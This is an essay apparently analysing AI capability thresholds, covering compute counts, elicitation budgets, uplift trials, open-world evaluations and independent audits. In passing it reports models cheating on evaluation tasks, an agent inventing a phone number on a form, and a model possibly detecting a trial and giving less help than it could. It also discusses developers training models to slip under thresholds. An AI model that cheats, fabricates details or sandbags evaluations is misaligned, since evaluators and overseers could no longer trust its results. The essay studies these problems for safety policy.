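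The EU's approach has aged better than theirs on whether to count training done after pretraining. They recommended counting only pretraining, partly because later training usually took about 1 per cent as much computing power, and at most about 14 per cent in the large cases they knew of. Ord cites a report that xAI used roughly as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pretraining when it made Grok 4, in which case counting only pretraining would have missed about half the total.

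Better training methods also increase what developers can achieve with 10^25 operations. The law journal article cites research in which such improvements had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a developer could match this year's 10^25-operation model with about 4 × 10^24 operations next year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a much faster rate, at which 1.7 × 10^23 would be enough. Regulators might respond by lowering the threshold, but Heim and Koessler point out that this would extend the rules to smaller developers with fewer resources. They add that regulators might have reason to raise the threshold if models near it turn out to pose little risk.

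Many researchers would keep the threshold and add rules for how people run models. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes this as the emerging position, but finds that proposals for such rules often ignore the technical means of enforcing them. Caparelli Piochi's paper, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget customers can set for a single call, test for dangerous capabilities at that budget, and keep full records of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses.

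Testing at the maximum budget would be clearly better than testing at a small fixed budget, but a limit on each call doesn't limit the whole task. An agent that makes 500 calls of 100,000 tokens each can use 50 million tokens, and the paper warns that tests of single calls miss what agents can do over many. A declared limit also can't be enforced once someone can download the parameters, so for open models the paper asks only for disclosure in the documentation.

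The paper acknowledges that its reforms would not cover distillation, because the smaller model gains ability without extra thinking time. To address this, it suggests requiring developers to disclose where a model's training data came from. This disclosure would also help the Commission find models whose operation count is low only because the computation went into the models they were distilled from.

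## What the cases share and what a more robust measure must specify

Training compute is easy to count, but it no longer corresponds to a fixed level of ability. Most other thresholds describe something worth worrying about, but evaluators can't easily tell when a model has reached it. The table gives each threshold rough ratings for specification (whether it fixes what to measure and under which conditions), agreement (whether competent teams would reach the same verdict) and tracking (whether models above the threshold are more dangerous than models below it).

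| Threshold or measure | Stated in | Specification | Agreement | Tracking | What reasoning models change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's levels | How much faster staff would have to work to match the AI's help | Partial | Weak | Partial | AI now supplies training data and grades, so the comparison without AI is unclear |
| Anthropic, AI research | A doubled pace of progress, or AI that can replace the research staff | Partial | Weak | Strong | Computing power and AI labor make each other more useful, so neither has a definite share of the speed-up |
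| OpenAI, High, self-improvement | An engineer's help for every researcher, compared with 2024 | Weak | Weak | Partial | The help depends on how much the company spends on running agents |
| OpenAI, Critical, self-improvement | A superhuman research agent, or a model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time | Weak | Weak | Strong, but late | More reinforcement learning on an old network can pass for a new generation |
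| METR's time horizon | Length of task, in human time, at 50 per cent success | Partial | Partial | Partial | Cheating and token limits can change the value severalfold |
| Benchmark score without a protocol | Share of tasks solved | Weak | Weak | Partial | The score depends on the budget and the harness |
| pass@k | Chance of at least one success in k attempts | Partial | Partial | Partial | Training can raise it for one attempt and lower it for hundreds |
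| Biological and cyber levels | What people could do with the model, or what it could do alone | Weak | Weak | Strong | A low score is weaker evidence that the ability is absent |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 training operations | Strong | Strong | Weak | Models with the same count differ much more in ability |
| OpenAI's proposed shared limits | Perplexity, plus other evaluations | Weak | Weak | Weak | Perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning |

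Only the EU's threshold is strong on both specification and agreement, but it is among the weakest on tracking. Even when a threshold is countable, someone has to choose the number. A former US executive order required reports at 10^26 operations, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. That is ten times the EU's figure, a difference about as large as Epoch AI's central estimate of what reasoning adds.

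In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) quotes one of the conditions: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." For most of the thresholds in the table, that assessment requires a good deal of judgement.

Capability thresholds are also hard to compare across companies. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that OpenAI's cyber levels depend on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much additional harm to expect. Suppose a model can automate attacks on well-defended networks, but its developer gives it only to a few dozen security teams. The model could reach OpenAI's High level but not Google DeepMind's. Anthropic dropped its cyber category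 in February 2026, though it still tests for cyber abilities.

### Whether the test, the protocol or the baseline is at fault

One response is that outcome thresholds remain well defined and only the tests need work. Reinforcement learning may make it easier for a novice to build a weapon with an AI's help, but it doesn't change what it means for a novice to build one. Similarly, a legal limit on lead in drinking water stays the same when chemists find a better way to measure lead.

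Anterola and colleagues show what such a threshold could look like in numbers. For each route to an attack, they calculate

$$\text{expected harm per year}=N\times P\times h,$$

where N is the number of attempts, P the chance that one succeeds and h the harm from a success. Suppose criminals make 2,000 attempts a year without AI, 1 per cent succeed, and each success costs $5 million, for a total of $100 million. With a new model they make 4,000 attempts and 2 per cent succeed, for a total of $400 million. The model has added $300 million. If tokens then become cheaper, and longer runs raise the success rate to 4 per cent, the model adds $700 million. A limit of $500 million would keep its meaning throughout, and test-time compute would affect only the numbers that go into the formula.

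The example also shows a problem with this view, because the model crossed the limit without changing. To apply an outcome threshold, an evaluator has to know how much attackers will spend, and the published definitions don't include that. The other inputs are uncertain too. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they describe their remaining values as illustrative. They decline to propose a working limit for biological attacks. They found no test that was unsaturated, widely accepted and broad enough to cover the whole path to an attack.

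A different answer is that a threshold has no definite meaning until someone fixes the budget and the protocol. Boiling is a clear concept, but a boiling point is incomplete without a pressure, since water boils at 100°C at sea level and at about 70°C on top of Everest. McFadyen and colleagues make the equivalent claim about AI tests, calling the budget, the feedback and the submission rules "part of the measurement definition". Their results support this, since a larger budget added about 12 points on some benchmarks and almost nothing on others.

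Fixing the protocol improves specification and agreement, but it does not improve tracking if the protocol poorly matches the danger. Two teams could agree on a model's score at 16,000 tokens while attackers use 50 million. The protocol therefore has to be based on the threat model, and the outcome wording is still useful for that.

The most pessimistic view concerns speed-ups, because measuring one requires comparing work done with and without AI. No company now builds frontier models without AI, so nobody can run that comparison, whereas an evaluator who doubts a budget can rerun the test with a larger one. A reader raised this problem in the comments on *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, with companies' dependence on AI for reasoning models' data and grades in mind, and that dependence has probably grown since. Asking how much AI speeds up such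 a company is a bit like asking how much electricity speeds up a car factory, which couldn't run without electricity even if its workers moved three times as fast.

This objection is serious for any threshold that credits part of a speed-up to AI, but much weaker for one that only measures speed. Anterola and colleagues propose such a speed-only threshold for AI research, in which evaluators choose a measure of progress, work out its past trend and check whether a new model breaks the trend. Like the test of overall progress suggested in the comments on Greenblatt's post, it doesn't require evaluators to determine what AI contributed, but a large purchase of chips could trigger it.

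### A fuller specification

Suppose a developer wants a threshold for models that could help criminals break into company networks. It needs a set of tasks that resemble the steps of such an attack, and the tasks should be unpublished so that models can't have trained on them. The number of tasks limits how precise the verdict can be. If evaluators draw n tasks at random and the score is near 50 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error is roughly

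$$\pm\frac{98}{\sqrt{n}}\ \text{percentage points},$$

which is 28 points for 12 tasks, 10 for 100 and 5 for 400.

The budget should be stated in both tokens and money. Another team needs the token figure to repeat the test, but attackers pay in money, and token prices differ between models and over time. McFadyen and colleagues note that results at high budgets are informative about well-resourced actors, and results at low budgets about misuse by people with fewer resources. The amounts below are only illustrative, but a specification should contain something like them.

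| Budget per task | Actor it represents |
|---|---|
| The product's own limits | A customer who can't get around them |
| $10 | An opportunist who tries many targets |
| $1,000 | A criminal group that wants to get into one valuable company |
| $100,000 | A government agency, or an AI company automating its own research |

For comparison, AISI's runs on its simulated corporate network cost at most about $80 each, so the criminal group could afford a dozen of them. Shah and colleagues similarly aim for about as much elicitation as a motivated bad actor would do. They considered doing more as a precaution but thought that would probably be too conservative. They call the right amount an open question because there is always another way to improve a model's performance.

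The harness is also part of the actor's specification. OpenAI's plain-language account of its Critical cyber level describes what Astra can do "with the right tools and access", and a full specification would list those tools. In this example, they could be the best harness a skilled team could assemble from public software on the date of the test.

Evaluators then have to decide how many attempts the budget may cover and what feedback the model gets after each one. For network intrusions, an automatic check on each attempt is realistic. Evaluators should also state which answer counts and when an attempt ends. Without feedback, at least 92 per cent of attempts on four of AISI's five main benchmarks ended because the model kept repeating an answer, not because it ran out of tokens. A different stopping rule could therefore change the score for the same nominal budget.

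Evaluators should decide how to count cheating before they run the test, since METR's three ways of counting it gave GPT-5.6 Sol three very different time horizons. If nobody can repair and rerun a task before the deadline, a cautious developer would count cheating on it as success.

A threshold of "50 per cent" also needs a rule for combining attempts. If an attacker can automatically check whether an attempt succeeded, the relevant figure is the share of tasks that the model solves at least once within the budget, not its average success rate on a single attempt.

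Thresholds for uplift or speed-up also need a dated baseline. Raman and colleagues recommend judging increases in risk against appropriate base cases, and Anterola and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's cyber threshold specifies a baseline ("without generative AI") while OpenAI's two cyber levels don't. A date is of limited use if nobody can still run the tools of that time, so a developer could keep an old model and its harness in working order for evaluators to repeat the comparison years later.

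Finally, the specification needs a rule for uncertain results. The developer could treat the model as over the threshold unless the whole 95 per cent interval lies below it. With 100 tasks, a score of 44 per cent has an interval of about 34 to 54, so the model would count as over a 50 per cent threshold. With 400 tasks, the same score has an interval of about 39 to 49, so the model would count as under it. The rule gives a developer who wants to avoid unnecessary safeguards a good reason to pay for a larger test.

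The complete threshold might then be as follows. A model crosses it by solving at least half of 400 unpublished intrusion tasks at least once each. It gets up to 500 million tokens or $1,000 per task, the best harness available from public software, and an automatic check on every attempt. Evaluators repair and rerun any task on which the model cheats, or else count it as solved. The model counts as having crossed the threshold unless the 95 per cent interval for the share of tasks it solves is entirely below half. The verdict lapses after six months, or sooner if the developer trains the model further, a much better harness appears or the price of computing falls sharply.

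### Two models and a 50 per cent line

Suppose evaluators test two models in this way at two budgets. Model A scores 40 per cent at $10 a task and 45 per cent at $1,000. Model B scores 20 per cent at $10 and 70 per cent at $1,000. The table adds estimates for $100, assuming each model's score rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in spending.

| Budget per task | Model A | Model B | Model B when computing costs a tenth as much |
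|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 40% | 20% | 45% |
| $100 | 42.5% | 45% | 70% |
| $1,000 | 45% | 70% | At least 70% |

An evaluator who tested only at $10 a task would think A was twice as capable as B. The ranking reverses at about $77, and B crosses the 50 per cent line at about $158. A would need about $100,000 a task to cross it, if its slow improvement continued that far. At $1,000, only B counts as over the line in a test with 400 tasks, because the interval for A's 45 per cent ends just under 50. With 100 tasks the interval would be wider, and A would count as over the line too.

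If computing becomes ten times cheaper, runs that cost $1,000 will cost $100, and B will score 70 per cent at that price without any retraining. B's classification under a threshold set only in tokens would not change, although many more people could afford a successful attack. B is now below a threshold of 50 per cent at $100, but it would reach that threshold once the price of computing fell to about 63 per cent of its current level. If prices halved every year, that would take roughly eight months.

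A developer who keeps B's whole curve, rather than only its score at $10, can work out in advance when this will happen. The curve also allows different duties to begin at different points. At the original prices, B might need strong protection against theft by a well-funded group but not extra safeguards on a product that actually limits customers to $10 of computing per task.

### Training toward the threshold

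One objection to specifying a measure in this much detail is that the more detailed the specification, the more closely a developer can copy it in training. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) argues that any task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough to optimise for. Training runs with reinforcement learning increasingly resemble benchmarks, and at least one leading platform for running tests is also a platform for training.

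Publishing the details of a safety threshold's test can make the results misleading in two ways. A model trained on similar tasks may cross the threshold without being much more dangerous, so its developer pays for unnecessary safeguards. A worse outcome is that a developer uses the details to stay under the threshold. It could train the model only on kinds of intrusion that the test doesn't cover and release it with a score of 44 per cent. A vague threshold is harder to game this precisely, but only because the developer can dispute its meaning instead.

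The best defence is for evaluators to publish the budget, harness and scoring rules but draw new tasks for each test, just as students can know the syllabus, length and pass mark of an exam without seeing the questions. This is more expensive than reusing one set of tasks, and it doesn't stop a developer from training on tasks of the same general type.

### Open-world evaluations

Kapoor and colleagues want to supplement benchmarks with a few long, messy tasks in real settings. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and researchers study the record of what the agent did instead of relying on a score. In their first experiment, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 built a simple breathing-exercise app and got it into Apple's App Store. It needed human help five times, but only once because of its own mistake, when it lost track of where some login details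 were. The record also showed that the agent had invented a phone number for one of Apple's forms, which a pass-or-fail score would have missed.

The experiment cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app took only $25 of that, and nearly all the rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had replied. Such projects can cost much more, as when Anthropic spent about $20,000 having AI agents write a C compiler.

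A developer would find it hard to train toward a one-off task in a changing environment, although agents may later come across published accounts of it. But open-world evaluations lose much of the agreement that a specification is meant to provide. Kapoor and colleagues, for example, had to decide whether a software crash was the agent's fault, and they acknowledge that this was a judgement call. One success also doesn't establish the success rate, and one failure shows very little. Nor can evaluators test a model by letting it attack a real hospital. Open-world evaluations are therefore better for identifying a possible danger than for ruling one out, so a success could require the developer to run a full assessment, but a failure shouldn't excuse it from one.

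### Uplift trials

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* treats uplift trials as one of the more demanding ways to test a model. A developer can often start by comparing a new model with an older one already judged safe. If that comparison is inconclusive, the developer can test for a skill that experts consider a bottleneck, such as laboratory technique. It can also simulate much of the threat and compare people who have the model with people who don't. The report adds that a new ability such as extended reasoning may need its own assessment, even in a model that looks weaker on traditional benchmarks.

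Such a comparison is slow and needs many participants, as the laboratory trial with 153 novices showed. Smaller trials are cheaper but harder to interpret. In Anthropic's trials with experts, Claude Opus 4 gave an uplift of 1.82 times and Opus 4.5 gave 1.97 times, just under the threshold of 2 that the company had set in advance. Anterola and colleagues point out that Anthropic gave no confidence intervals for these small samples, so the true uplift from Opus 4.5 could easily be above 2. Opus 4.6 then seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. That might have been noise, or the model might have detected the trial and given less help than it could.

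A trial also misses anything its participants don't do. If they have 16 hours and an ordinary chat window, the result is weak evidence about what a group could do with six months and its own harness. But developers can't easily train toward the result, because no company can put hundreds of laboratory novices inside a reinforcement learning loop. The more realistic worry is that training could make a model unhelpful on the trial's tasks while leaving similar abilities intact.

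### Margins for future elicitation

Attackers may use a model for years after the developer has tested it, and over that time they will get better harnesses and cheaper computing. Raman and colleagues recommend safety margins that allow for such uncertainty. In 2024, Heim and Koessler suggested that regulators might allow a margin of about tenfold in training compute for later improvements, though they expected such gains to have a limit. By Epoch AI's central estimate, the first reasoning models would have used up that margin, and exceeded it on some maths tests.

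A safety margin in percentage points can flag the wrong model. In the example, evaluators who test at $10 might lower the threshold from 50 to 40 per cent. That would flag model A, which hardly improves with more spending, and miss model B. A margin in budget works better. If the relevant attacker can spend $100, evaluators could test at $1,000 and keep the original threshold, which only B would cross.

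The size of the margin should depend on how fast elicitation improves and how soon the developer can respond. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) recommends tracking how the gains from such improvements grow in order to set the margin. Suppose each year's improvements are worth a threefold increase in budget. A developer who retests every six months and can withdraw the model needs a margin of about 1.7 times. Nobody can withdraw openly published parameters, so a margin that covers three years of improvement would have to be 27 times.

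Increasing the budget from $100 to $1,000 per task raises the maximum bill for 400 tasks from $40,000 to $400,000. A larger margin also puts safeguards on more models that turn out to be harmless. A budget margin doesn't account for improvements that more computing couldn't have produced, such as changing the harness so that it no longer discards the model's reasoning. Publishing a margin also doesn't prevent training toward the test, because a developer can aim for the new threshold as easily as the old one.

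### Independent determination

None of these measures prevents a developer from choosing the most favourable reading of its own results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors with access to confidential information check companies' safety claims. The auditors would choose their own measures instead of only confirming the company's. Their findings would list the assumptions they rest on and lapse when those no longer held, so the verdict on model B would need to be reviewed if the price of computing fell tenfold.

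The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them, and they could rule out serious deception only at the highest. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level for frontier developers generally, which matches the best current practice. They recommend the next level up as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and they don't think the top two are feasible yet. Audits would take staff time and could delay releases, and there are too few qualified auditors. If the company chooses and pays the auditor, it may look for a lenient one, so Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

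Auditors offer the most practical protection against training toward the test, because they can hold the secret tasks. But if auditors run those tasks on the developer's servers, the developer could in principle record them, so auditors would need secure machines or new tasks each time. An auditor can also establish that a model scored 44 per cent under the agreed protocol without knowing whether 50 per cent was the right threshold. If companies set their own thresholds, a careful auditor may only confirm that a weak one was properly applied.

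Anterola and colleagues therefore propose common minimum thresholds, which any company could exceed, and a shared procedure for measuring them. Auditors could use these to compare companies now, but enforcing them would require a body with the power to inspect and penalise. OpenAI has proposed shared limits that would require companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass each one. According to InfoCom, this proposal leaves open how the limits would be enforced and what role governments would have.
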